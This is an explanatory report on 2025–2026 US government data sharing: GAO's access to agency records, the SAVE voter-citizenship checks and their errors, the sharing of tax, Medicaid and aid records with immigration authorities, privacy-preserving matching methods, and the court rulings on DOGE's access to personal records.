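Agencies have reason to be cautious about sharing security details, because a list of weaknesses in their systems could help an attacker. GAO answered that it had routinely received such information in earlier cybersecurity audits, including from some of these agencies, and had kept it confidential. Without the missing records, Congress cannot check whether the agencies followed their own rules, and GAO concluded that Congress and the public therefore "lack assurance" that the teams protected the data. The missing records are not evidence that anyone misused it.

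### GAO's power to obtain records

Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and finances, and lets GAO inspect their records. GAO must keep the information as confidential as the agency must. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send the agency's head a formal written request. The agency has 20 days to identify what it is withholding and explain why. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president, the attorney general, OMB and Congress, and sue for the record after another 20 days.

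The law bars GAO from suing for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts. The president or the director of OMB can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. GAO can subpoena some records from people outside the federal government, but not from agencies.

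The oceanic agency's objection looks weak under these rules because the Comptroller General may start an evaluation without any request. The law requires GAO to evaluate programs when either chamber of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks, and a ranking member is not a committee. In practice, the objection could still block much of the minority party's oversight. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told staff in May 2026 that several agencies had used it. Some had also refused kinds of records that GAO had previously received without difficulty. She told NOTUS that GAO was working through these "access issues".

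Suing is a slow and uncertain way for GAO to get records. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of injury that gives someone standing to sue. GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress expressly confirmed that GAO may sue for agency records, which strengthens its position. But Congress cannot waive the constitutional requirement of standing, so an agency could raise the same defense again.

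GAO also has practical reasons to negotiate, since it depends on agencies' cooperation for hundreds of other audits. Its political position is also difficult. The Daily Herald reported that Russell Vought, the director of OMB, had questioned whether GAO should exist. Before suing, GAO would have to report an agency's refusal to Vought's office, among others, and he could block some suits by signing a certificate.

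Delay can make even a successful lawsuit less useful, because evidence may disappear in the meantime. The labor board deleted its DOGE team's accounts on the personnel systems within weeks of the assignment's end.

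## Merging agency databases and using them for other purposes, 2025 and 2026

On March 20, 2025, the day a federal judge restricted DOGE's access to Social Security data, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025), directing agency heads across the government to eliminate "information silos", the barriers that keep one agency from using another's data. The stated aim was to find overpayments and fraud. Over the next 18 months, agencies also sought or used tax, health, benefit and Social Security records to find people to deport and voters who might not be citizens.

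### The order and its limits

The order requires agency heads to give officials designated by them or the president "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems for work against waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies must authorize the sharing and "consolidation" of records. They had 30 days to rescind or change internal guidance that hindered this, and to send OMB a list of regulations that might need to be eliminated, including their Privacy Act notices.

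The order also requires agency heads to seek "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, even if a contractor holds the data. The Labor Department is to get the same access to unemployment records. The White House's own files are exempt because the order's definition of "agency" leaves out the Executive Office of the President.

A president can cancel earlier executive orders and internal guidance but cannot repeal a statute, and the order's main commands apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law". The Privacy Act, the matching act of 1988 and the secrecy rules for tax returns therefore still apply. But agencies have considerable discretion under those laws, since each writes its own routine uses. The order sets no rules on how long a recipient may keep records, who corrects errors in them, or whether officials may reuse them for purposes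 other than fighting fraud. In December 2025 Representative Erin Houchin introduced *H.R. 6749* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would write the order into law so that a later president could not revoke it alone.

### Central files, shared software and linked searches

People on both sides of the dispute use the word "database" for very different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens to the records | Example from 2025 and 2026 |
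|---|---|---|
| Central database | Agencies copy their records into one file | None known to cover the whole government |
| Shared software | Agencies use the same product on their own data | Palantir's Foundry |
| Linked search | One agency's query runs against another's records | SAVE and Social Security |
| One-off transfer | One agency sends another a file | Taxpayers' addresses sent to immigration officials |

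The differences matter for security and the law. A linked search can leave each record where it is, while a transfer creates a copy that the sender no longer controls. Agencies can use the same software without exchanging any data, but doing so makes a later merger easier because their records are already in compatible formats.

The argument over shared software centers on Palantir, a data-analysis company. Its Foundry product connects an organization's separate files so that staff can see, for example, every record about one person or company. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the administration had expanded Palantir's federal work and that several agencies were using Foundry, which could make it easier to merge their data. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a longtime customer, had agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it choose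 and track people for deportation.

Palantir denied that it was building a master database of Americans. It said that its customers own their data and decide how to use it, and that Foundry restricts and logs what each user can see. Such software normally works this way, and contracts with several agencies don't prove that anyone has joined their files. But customers set the permissions that Palantir's controls enforce, so two agencies that decide to combine their records can use the software to do it. Protection against this therefore depends on the agencies and the law.

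### How SAVE became a search of Social Security records

The best-documented link between agencies is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), the Homeland Security service that checks immigration and citizenship status. Congress created it in 1986 to help agencies check whether noncitizens qualified for certain benefits. For nearly four decades it mainly searched Homeland Security's immigration files, one person at a time, using an immigration number. It usually could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States.

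Five days after the silos order, Trump ordered Homeland Security to help election officials check voters' citizenship and told Social Security to make its data available. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the system that followed. A state uploads a list of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. Homeland Security passes the list to Social Security, whose software reports whether the number, name and birth date each match its records. The software also returns the person's state or country of birth, any immigration number on file, and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. Homeland Security then gives the state a shorter answer, including citizenship status if the system can confirm it.

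If a state supplies only part of a Social Security number and the software finds a match, Social Security gives Homeland Security all nine digits. Homeland Security also creates a record of each person checked and keeps it for ten years. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the result a "centralized federal database". The system builds a central file from its own searches, though it does not copy the whole Social Security file. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) reported that the system had scanned at least 67 million registrations by September 2026.

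### What SAVE found on the voter rolls

The first bulk searches flagged very few people, and some of those were citizens. The figures below come from ProPublica, The Texas Tribune, PBS News and Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026):

| Place | Registered voters | Flagged as possible noncitizens | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 18 million | 2,724 (0.015%) | At least 87 were citizens, in 29 counties |
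| Travis County, Texas | – | 97 | At least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens |
| Duval County, Texas | – | 3 | All were citizens |
| Louisiana | 2.8 million | 390 (0.014%) | – |
| Georgia | – | 2,549 | Most were not registered voters |

The Georgia number was also misleading. Homeland Security described the 2,549 people as registrants, but Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most were still "pending" applicants whom the state had not put on the rolls.

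In December 2026 News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported on an examination of SAVE, the DHS system, in which 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens. If that rate held for the 2,724 people flagged in Texas, about 600 of them would be citizens, or one in 30,000 of the state's registered voters. Because noncitizens are so rare on the rolls, SAVE could be right about nearly every voter and still be wrong about one in five of the people it flags.

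The Washington Times (2026) reported that Homeland Security had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99 to 97 percent, and that the measured rate had slipped from 99 to 98 percent in 2025. That rate is the share of records that staff verified correctly in manual reviews. The remaining 2 percent can't be the error rate for voter rolls, since wrongly flagging 2 percent of Texas voters would have produced 360,000 false flags.

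Many of the mistakes come from outdated citizenship records. Someone who gets a Social Security number as an immigrant and later becomes a citizen does not have to tell Social Security, because the change may not affect any benefit. If they don't report it, the old status stays in the file, and the software can match them to the correct record but still return the wrong citizenship status. The errors fall mainly on naturalized citizens. One of the plaintiffs, a citizen in Virginia, tried and failed to update the record before the November 2025 elections. Social Security had warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programs but might be out of date for other uses, and Homeland Security had warned of "incomplete or false results".

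What happens to a flagged voter depends on the state. Homeland Security tells election officials to ask the voter for proof of citizenship. The Texas secretary of state's office told counties to remove people who didn't respond, so a citizen who didn't answer the letter could lose the ability to vote, much as an unanswered letter led to a fraud finding in Michigan. Texas officials canceled the registrations of some citizens whom federal records had listed as noncitizens. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes the case of Anthony Nel, a naturalized citizen in Texas who was wrongly flagged.

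SAVE can still be useful as a first check. It narrowed 18 million Texas voters to 2,724, few enough for county staff to check against driver's license files or naturalization papers before writing to anyone. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, described a December report with a similar conclusion, that the system is flawed but valuable to election officials as an initial screen.

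### The legal fight over SAVE

On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan set the expanded system aside. She held that Homeland Security had no statutory authority for it, that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it arbitrarily.

The appeal was mostly about the Social Security Act, which makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if the government obtains or maintains them under a law passed since October 1990. In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), the government said that nothing in the law stopped it from telling states whether it could verify a voter's citizenship. It relied partly on a 1996 statute that requires Homeland Security to answer states' questions about immigration status. It also argued that the records dated from before 1990 and that the system did not "disclose"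 them.

On September 4, the appeals court refused to pause the ruling, with Judge Gregory Katsas dissenting. The majority pointed out that the same 1996 law expressly lets employers check names and numbers against Social Security's files and limits what the agency can return, but the duty to answer states' questions has no such provision. The judges declined to rely on the government's other arguments because it had raised them only after losing, though they left a later panel free to do so.

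On September 25 the Supreme Court put Sooknanan's ruling on hold, with three justices dissenting. States may use the expanded system while the appeal continues, but no court has issued a final ruling on whether it is lawful. The Supreme Court's order came too late to have much effect on the November elections, because federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election. In a separate case, a Florida federal court had ordered Homeland Security to restore the new functions for several states under a settlement, and that order is also on appeal.

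Homeland Security kept using Social Security data while Sooknanan's ruling was in force. According to PBS News, the administration told the courts that officials still used the data "in certain cases", including to help determine whether someone had voted illegally. Homeland Security also began its own search for noncitizen voters in August 2026. A federal whistleblower called the effort rushed and full of errors, and the department said it was working diligently and professionally.

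Courts treated two related efforts differently. The Justice Department had been collecting states' unredacted voter files to compare them with immigration databases. In October 2026 a federal judge in Washington struck down that policy, reasoning that Congress wrote the voting laws behind it to protect the right to vote, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. But in August the Supreme Court (2026) had granted a stay in litigation over another executive order, which tells Homeland Security to compile a "State Citizenship List" for every state. These lists would go further than SAVE because Homeland Security would create them without waiting for a state to ask about anyone.

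### Tax and Medicaid records for immigration enforcement

The conflict between purposes is clearest with tax returns. The IRS encourages people to pay tax whatever their immigration status, and many immigrants without legal status file returns using a special taxpayer number. In April 2025 Treasury and Homeland Security signed an agreement under which ICE could ask the IRS for addresses. The departments relied on an exception in Section 6103 for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The exception requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant.

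ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS gave it addresses for about 47,000 of them. A request that large is hard to see as a collection of individual criminal investigations. In November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted further sharing, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. The IRS acknowledged in February 2026 that it had sent some people's addresses even though ICE had not included adequate addresses for them in its request. But that same month, an appeals court in a different lawsuit refused to block the agreement, so the scope of the exception for criminal investigations remained in dispute.

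Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, holds addresses, immigration details and medical claims for tens of millions of people. In June 2025 CMS gave Homeland Security data on enrollees in several states, and the following month it agreed to let ICE search its files for people's identities and locations. California and other states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria first blocked the sharing for those states, then ruled in December 2025 that ICE could obtain basic details, such as addresses, of people in the country unlawfully, but not their medical information. By then the agencies had explained their policy more clearly, and immigration law gives Homeland Security some right to information that other agencies hold about noncitizens.

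Neither use was an audit. The IRS and CMS could have checked for improper payments without giving ICE a single address.

### Food aid and family aid

The dispute over food stamps began in May 2025, when the Agriculture Department ordered states and their payment contractors to hand over five years of data on applicants and recipients. The data included names, birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers, according to Food Manufacturing's *Privacy, Hunger Groups Sue Over USDA Attempt to Collect Personal Data*. A department spokesperson told NPR that the purpose was to remove data silos, as Trump's order required. The department's lawyers were still working out whether it needed a new Privacy Act notice, which suggests that it made the demand before settling the legal basis.

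The department published a notice that June, and many states complied. Others sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from withholding money from the plaintiff states for refusing to comply.

In 2026, by contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the notice first for its records on recipients of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the cash-aid program. The notice, dated June 23, lets HHS add data from other agencies to these records and share them more widely. NCLEJ's *Privacy Groups Sue HHS Over Expanded Access to Sensitive TANF Records* notes that the notice names Homeland Security and Social Security as possible sources. A new routine use lets HHS disclose the records to organizations that help with "program integrity reviews or projects". The complaint in *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health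 and Human Services* (2026) argues that this could cover almost any agency or company, including Homeland Security.

HHS has a real oversight problem because the program, like some others, produces no estimate of improper payments, so its error rate is unknown. JURIST's *Twenty-four states and DC sue Trump administration to block DHS access* (2026) quotes the policy's purpose, which includes ordinary audit tasks such as checking work requirements, time limits and the completeness of states' data. The policy also covers recipients' citizenship or immigration status, which affects eligibility, but the plaintiff states fear that Homeland Security will use the same information for deportations.

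HHS could estimate the missing error rate from a sample of cases, without a national file of everyone in a recipient's household. A full file would be better for finding people who collect aid in two states. The notice does not limit HHS to either task, so the permitted uses depend largely on what "program integrity" means.

The nonprofits sued in Brooklyn on August 3, and their lawyers told the judge that the disclosure had "no statutory authority whatsoever" (Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data*). The judge declined to block the plan because the nonprofits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, but did not settle whether the plan is legal. The case was still open in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Make the Road States v. Department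 of Health and Human Services* (2026), and 24 states and the District of Columbia had brought their own challenge.

### How strong is the case for merging?

Supporters of merging databases argue that an agency cannot detect some fraud from its own records alone. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the silos order as a way to find waste and fraud, and Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025), an opinion article, described silos as a long-standing obstacle to accountability. Supporters are right that a state's own records do not show whether someone also collects benefits elsewhere, and that a benefit office may not know that a recipient has died.

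Death records provide the best evidence for merging databases, as Treasury's savings from the full death file showed. SAVE also finds far more dead people than noncitizens. In Georgia, it identified 42,776 dead registrants, almost 17 for every possible noncitizen. A Justice Department official said publicly that checks of 47.5 million voter records nationwide had found more than 260,000 dead people. A dead person on the rolls usually indicates slow paperwork rather than a fraudulent vote, but the match still helps officials correct the list.

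Evidence on duplicate benefits is weaker. In November 2025 Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said food-stamp data from complying states showed about 186,000 dead people receiving benefits and 500,000 people receiving them twice. The department did not publish the data behind those numbers at the time. Without knowing how many matches caseworkers had confirmed, nobody could tell how many involved fraud and how many involved people who had recently died, moved to another state or shared a name and birth date with someone else.

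Detecting false identities is a stronger example, but it doesn't require a merger. The pandemic committee found its questionable Social Security numbers by sending queries to Social Security, which did not have to hand over its file. A merged file has a clearer advantage in network analysis, because an investigator looking for a fraud ring may not know which shared address or bank account will matter. The Recovery Operations Center found the 42 shell-like companies through that kind of open-ended search.

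Agencies reported that failing to use data they could already access caused far more improper payments than lacking access did, which also limits how much money wider access could save.

### And the case against it?

The security objection is that a thief who breaks into a central file gets everything at once. This happened on a smaller scale at the Office of Personnel Management, which disclosed in 2015 that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Separate systems limit what each break-in exposes, though they are not automatically safer, since a small agency may protect its data badly and an attacker needs only one weak system. Every extra copy also needs its own protection, and GAO's audits found that agencies often could not show what protection they had given DOGE's users. POGO, a watchdog group, similarly called the silos order contrary to good security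 practice.

SAVE supports the objection that merging databases spreads errors. An outdated citizenship entry did little harm in a Social Security file used to pay benefits, but it could lead to someone losing their voter registration once election officials relied on it. The Texas Tribune reported that Homeland Security had to correct information it had sent to at least five states. A central system makes such corrections easier to distribute, but they work only if someone discovers the mistake and every recipient updates its own copy.

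Critics also expect people to avoid services if the government might use their records against them. There is good evidence that fear can have this effect. In a December 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, a research organization, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of hurting their chances of a green card. The survey does not measure the effect of data sharing, because the government was then considering an immigration rule that counted benefit use against applicants. If people do stop filing taxes or seeking treatment, the government may appear to save money on benefits while losing more elsewhere.

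The remaining objection is that a merged file lets an official start with a person and look for an address, a family member or a reason to investigate, whereas an auditor starts with a payment and checks whether it was proper. This has already happened with the tax and Medicaid agreements, since ICE wanted to locate people. The unreviewed "Voter Data Agreement" at Social Security shows that such requests can also come from outside the government. This objection is stronger than the fear of a breach because it applies even when the security works perfectly and every user has permission.

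### Checking records without merging them

Auditors can answer many questions with only a small part of another agency's file. The simplest way to limit what agencies share is a yes-or-no query. A benefit office sends a name, birth date and Social Security number, and the Social Security Administration replies "match" or "no match". The office never sees the correct birth date or anyone else's record.

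Even a yes answer can reveal information, as the appeals court noted in the SAVE case. An official who knows a person's name, number and year of birth could find the exact birth date in at most 366 queries by trying every day of that year. The answering agency can prevent this by limiting repeated attempts and logging each query. It also needs a rule against keeping the questions, because a list of everyone a welfare office asked about is in effect a list of welfare applicants. Such a list can grow quickly, as it has in SAVE's ten-year records.

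Pseudonymized records allow more complicated searches. Before sharing its file, each agency replaces every Social Security number with a code, using the same formula and secret key as the others. An auditor can see that the person coded 7F3A received food stamps in two states without knowing who that person is, and ask the states to identify only that person. If the agencies also encode addresses and bank account numbers, the auditor can look for clusters of linked claims.

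The secret key is essential because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers. Without a key, a computer could quickly calculate the code for each one and recover every number in the file. Someone independent of the auditors should hold the key. Other details, such as an unusual job in a small town, can still identify a person. Pseudonyms also do not make an unexplained risk model lawful, as the Dutch SyRI system shows.

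The Agriculture Department already had such a system. In 2018 Congress ordered it to set up a national clearinghouse to catch people who receive food stamps in more than one state. States turn participants' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into codes before uploading them, and must check a match before cutting anyone's benefits. States were still joining when the department demanded their raw data. The clearinghouse cannot verify someone's income or detect a forged document, but it weakens the argument that finding duplicates requires a national file of names and addresses.

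Private set intersection goes further, by letting two agencies find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose a benefit agency pays Ana, Ben and Carla, and a records agency lists Ben, Dev and Eve as dead. Both use a public formula to turn each person's Social Security number into a starting number. Each then "locks" its numbers by raising them to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The benefit agency's secret power is 3 and the records agency's is 5:

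| List | Person | Starting number | Locked by its own agency | Locked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Ana | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Benefits | Ben | 9 | 16 | **6** |
| Benefits | Carla | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Deaths | Ben | 9 | 8 | **6** |
| Deaths | Dev | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Deaths | Eve | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The benefit agency sends 18, 16 and 12. The records agency locks them again and returns 3, 6 and 18 in the same order. It also sends its own locked numbers, shuffled, and the benefit agency locks those again to get 6, 8 and 2. The order of locking doesn't matter, because (x³)⁵ and (x⁵)³ both equal x¹⁵, so Ben's number is 6 on both lists. The 6 is second among the returned numbers, and Ben was the benefit agency's second entry, so the agency knows he is on the death list. It also learns that the list has two other people on it, but not who they are. The records agency learns only how many people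 the benefit agency asked about.

Anyone could break this example by trying every possible power, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical. The extra computing is affordable because one processor core, at 10,000 calculations a second, could lock 70 million records in about two hours. Programming, testing and agreeing on formats would probably cost more.

Private set intersection misses a true match if one digit of a Social Security number is wrong, and versions that tolerate spelling mistakes usually reveal more or take longer to run. An agency could cheat by adding millions of invented or borrowed numbers to its list to see which ones match, so an auditor should be able to inspect the lists. The method would also have repeated SAVE's main error, because encrypting an old citizenship record doesn't update it. A caseworker would still have to check that Ben is dead before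 stopping his payments.

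## What the courts decided about access to personal records, 2025 and 2026

DOGE's teams received full personal records rather than coded ones, and from February 2025 unions, retirees' groups and federal employees sued to stop them. The plaintiffs argued that agencies broke the Privacy Act simply by opening the records to people who had no right to see them. They did not claim at first that anyone had stolen or leaked their data. By late October 2026 one court had ruled for them on the merits, against the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds the government's personnel records. Most of the other rulings were provisional.

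Because the Privacy Act rarely allows injunctions, the plaintiffs relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. In the OPM case, Judge Denise Cote dismissed the separate Privacy Act claims in April 2025 but let the plaintiffs argue under the APA that OPM had acted unlawfully by violating the Privacy Act.

A preliminary injunction restrains a party until the court decides the case, and a stay suspends a court's order while a higher court considers it. For both, judges estimate who is likely to win. Summary judgment decides a claim without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts that matter.

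| Date | Federal court | Agencies | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 24, 2025 | Maryland | Treasury, Education, OPM | Restricted DOGE's access | Interim; appeals court vacated it August 12, 2025 |
| April 17, 2025 | Maryland | Social Security | Restricted DOGE's access | Interim; Supreme Court stayed it June 6, 2025; appeals court vacated it April 10, 2026 |
| June 9, 2025 | New York | OPM | Restricted DOGE's access | Interim |
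| March 31, 2026 | Washington, D.C. | Labor, Health and Human Services, consumer bureau | Denied summary judgment to both sides | Merits undecided |
| July 29, 2026 | Virginia | OPM, Treasury | Refused to dismiss the case | Merits undecided |
| October 20, 2026 | New York | OPM | Found that OPM broke the law | Merits decided; remedy to come |

### Is access an injury if nothing leaks?

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A violation of a statute is not enough by itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an injury must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. The plaintiffs in the DOGE cases compared their injuries to intrusion upon seclusion, an old privacy wrong.

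A person commits intrusion upon seclusion by intentionally intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Opening someone's mail or going through their wallet counts, even if the intruder tells no one what was inside.

On August 12, 2025, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, rejected the comparison in *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, a case about Treasury, the Education Department and OPM. According to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court* (2025), Judge Julius Richardson wrote that the rule against this wrong protects people from unease in places where they should be at peace. He thought other privacy rules, such as the one against publishing private facts, fit sensitive information better. In his view, the harm came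 from knowing that someone was snooping on you in particular, and each plaintiff was one row in databases with millions of rows.

Eight months later, the full court of 15 judges considered the question in the Social Security case, and nine disagreed with him. In the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), Judge Toby Heytens consulted the Restatement of Torts, a standard summary of the law on civil wrongs, in which four of the six examples of intrusion give no indication that the victim knew about it. Heytens compared this to trespass, which still counts as trespass when the owner is away. He also saw no reason to excuse an invasion of privacy more easily because it affected millions of people rather than one.

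The government pointed out that the plaintiffs did not mind other Social Security employees seeing the same records. Heytens answered with a hypothetical in which a psychiatrist gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. He reasoned that the patient has suffered an injury, even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office, because only the psychiatrist had permission to read the journal.

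The real case is harder than that example because the janitor reads the journal, whereas the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had looked at their records. Cote had already faced this difficulty in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. She relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that secretly recording someone is an intrusion even if nobody plays the recording. But an unused account, unlike a recorder, captures nothing, so Richardson's objection is strongest for people whose records nobody opened.

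His rule would also leave many people with no way to sue, because logs like Treasury's may not show whose records someone viewed.

District judges have mostly sided with the plaintiffs on standing since then. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026) reported that on March 4, 2026, a judge in Washington let federal employees' claims proceed to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, because the employees had adequately alleged a concrete injury. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, the government conceded that the full Fourth Circuit had rejected its standing argument. It can still make that argument in other circuits and at the Supreme Court.

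### Were DOGE's staff employees who needed the records?

The agencies relied on the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, which covers only their own staff. In her June 2025 opinion, Cote examined the DOGE staff's employment status and need for the records in detail, though at that stage she was deciding only what the plaintiffs were likely to prove.

Cote first held that granting access to a record is itself a disclosure, which is also how OMB guidance from 1975 defines the term. OPM had given 17 DOGE staff and three of its own leaders access to at least 14 systems, nearly always with administrator rights. The government argued that OPM had disclosed records only to the four of these people who had logged in by March 6, 2025. Counting log-ins would also have missed some of the data, because OPM's career staff had extracted employees' names and email addresses for DOGE staff who were building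 a government-wide email system.

To decide who employs someone with several government posts, courts look at what the person does, where they work and who supervises them. One DOGE engineer had a 180-day appointment at OPM, another appointment at Social Security, and assignments to the U.S. DOGE Service and two other agencies. Cote thought the engineer probably took direction from the DOGE Service and so was not an OPM employee. If she was right, OPM broke the law by giving the engineer access, however useful the records were. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued in a later brief for the plaintiffs that many DOGE staff at OPM were in practice employees of other agencies.

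Judge John Bates found the same question too uncertain to decide on the written record in a case concerning the Labor Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He denied summary judgment to both sides on March 31, 2026, according to Law360's *Summary Judgment Denied For Unions, Government On APA Claims In DOGE Access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* explains that the parties still disputed whether DOGE had arranged its staff's jobs so that the staff were not really the agencies' employees, and whether the agencies had changed their access rules for DOGE.

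The government argued that DOGE's staff needed access because nobody can fix a system, or find fraud in it, without examining it first. Musk told Fox News that the government's databases "don't talk to each other" and that this was its biggest vulnerability to fraud, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*. Richardson accepted a version of the argument in the August 2025 ruling, which Education Week (2025) quoted. He wrote that DOGE's staff had a broad duty to improve their agencies and "would seem hard-pressed to know what needs improvement" without "getting a lay of the land".

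This argument has some merit, because an investigator often cannot say in advance which records will matter. But an engineer can learn how a database works from its design documents and invented records, without seeing anyone's bank account. When OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, requested access for three engineers on January 27, 2025, he wrote that an "architecture level" explanation of the systems might help them. He also wrote that "we don't have immediate plans to change anything" but might need to move quickly.

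Cote treated that email as evidence that the engineers did not need the records. She held that a possible future need does not satisfy the exception, and that OPM could have granted administrator access within minutes if a real need arose. On February 6, the agency's chief information officer, Greg Hogan, wrote that "we have never needed access" to two of the personnel systems, and OPM removed the engineers' access to both. The government objected that OPM should not have to write a memo justifying every account. Cote agreed, but said her conclusion did not depend on missing paperwork.

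### Would anonymized data have been enough?

The dispute over fraud detection was sharper at Social Security, where the DOGE team's stated tasks included finding waste, fraud and abuse. Judge Robert King, dissenting in the Fourth Circuit case, wrote that the agency's own staff had long done the same work under rules that required anonymized data whenever possible. He wrote that the agency's evidence suggested, at most, that DOGE's work might take longer without names.

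Judge Ellen Hollander's April 2025 injunction followed this approach. It allowed DOGE staff with the proper training and background checks to see all anonymized data and any specific identifiable records they needed. To answer Musk's question about dead beneficiaries, an analyst could have counted people over 120 with no date of death, checked which of them were receiving payments, and asked for the names of only those few.

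Anonymized data would not have been enough for every task. An analyst cannot compare Social Security's file with another agency's list unless both use the same codes, and cannot check whether a person's documents are genuine without knowing who the person is. The injunction allowed for such cases, but the team would have had to explain what it needed each time. This would have been slow, and perhaps impossible for some open-ended searches.

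No appeals court has made a final decision on how much access a fraud search justifies. Richardson was predicting who would win. The full Fourth Circuit later overruled other parts of his opinion but did not address need. The Supreme Court said only that the team could have the records "in order for those members to do their work", and did not explain why the work required names.

### The Social Security injunction

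A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order would benefit the public. Hollander found that all four requirements were met. Besides limiting the data DOGE's team could see, she ordered its members to delete personal information they already had and to remove any software they had installed.

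On April 30, 2025, the full Fourth Circuit refused to suspend her order. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) quotes King's view that the DOGE team had received more access than "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees". The Supreme Court granted the government's request for a stay on June 6. The majority listed the legal factors and said they favored the government, but did not explain how. *Bonus 203* (Vladeck, 2026), a law professor's newsletter, describes the dissent by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who thought it was far from clear that the public would benefit from giving DOGE unrestricted access before the courts had decided whether DOGE was entitled to it.

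The Fourth Circuit then considered the injunction itself and vacated it on April 10, 2026. Nine judges found standing and nine voted to vacate, but they were not the same nine:

| Judges | Did the plaintiffs have standing? | Vote on the injunction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heytens and two others | Yes | Vacate | No irreparable harm |
| Richardson and five others | No | Vacate | The Supreme Court's stay was binding; no irreparable harm |
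| King and five others | Yes | Keep | Irreparable harm, even on the original record |

Harm is legally irreparable only if a court cannot remedy it at the end of the case. Heytens identified two possible remedies: damages, which the Privacy Act allows for willful violations, and a later order requiring DOGE's staff to destroy any data they had obtained illegally. Three judges in Washington had relied on one or the other when refusing early orders against DOGE in similar cases.

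Neither damages nor an order to destroy the data looks dependable. In *FAA v. Cooper*, the Supreme Court limited damages under the Privacy Act to proven financial loss, and most people whose records DOGE could see have lost no money. Heytens did not discuss that limit, although he faulted the plaintiffs for making little effort to explain why damages would be inadequate. An order to destroy data works only if the government knows where all the copies are. The record before Hollander suggested that it did, because the data had gone to a small group inside the government. King replied that waiting would let "the proverbial genie out of the bottle".

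Heytens gave another reason, unrelated to the harm itself. The Supreme Court's stay would last until the justices had finished with the case, so the injunction could not protect anyone before then, whatever the appeals court decided.

### The corrected record

The government did not correct its statements to Hollander about DOGE's access until January 2026, four months after the appeal hearing. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but put them in a footnote. He wrote that an appeals court reviews a judge's decision on the evidence she had at the time, and that Hollander could consider the new facts when the case returned to her.

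King thought this rewarded the government for its false statements. The rules of appeal allow a trial court to correct material errors in the record even after sending it to a higher court, and Hollander had done so. King accepted that judges should ignore events after an injunction. But the corrections concerned earlier events, so in his view they showed what the facts had been when the injunction was issued. He would have upheld the injunction, and thought the court should at least have sent the case back without ruling on it.

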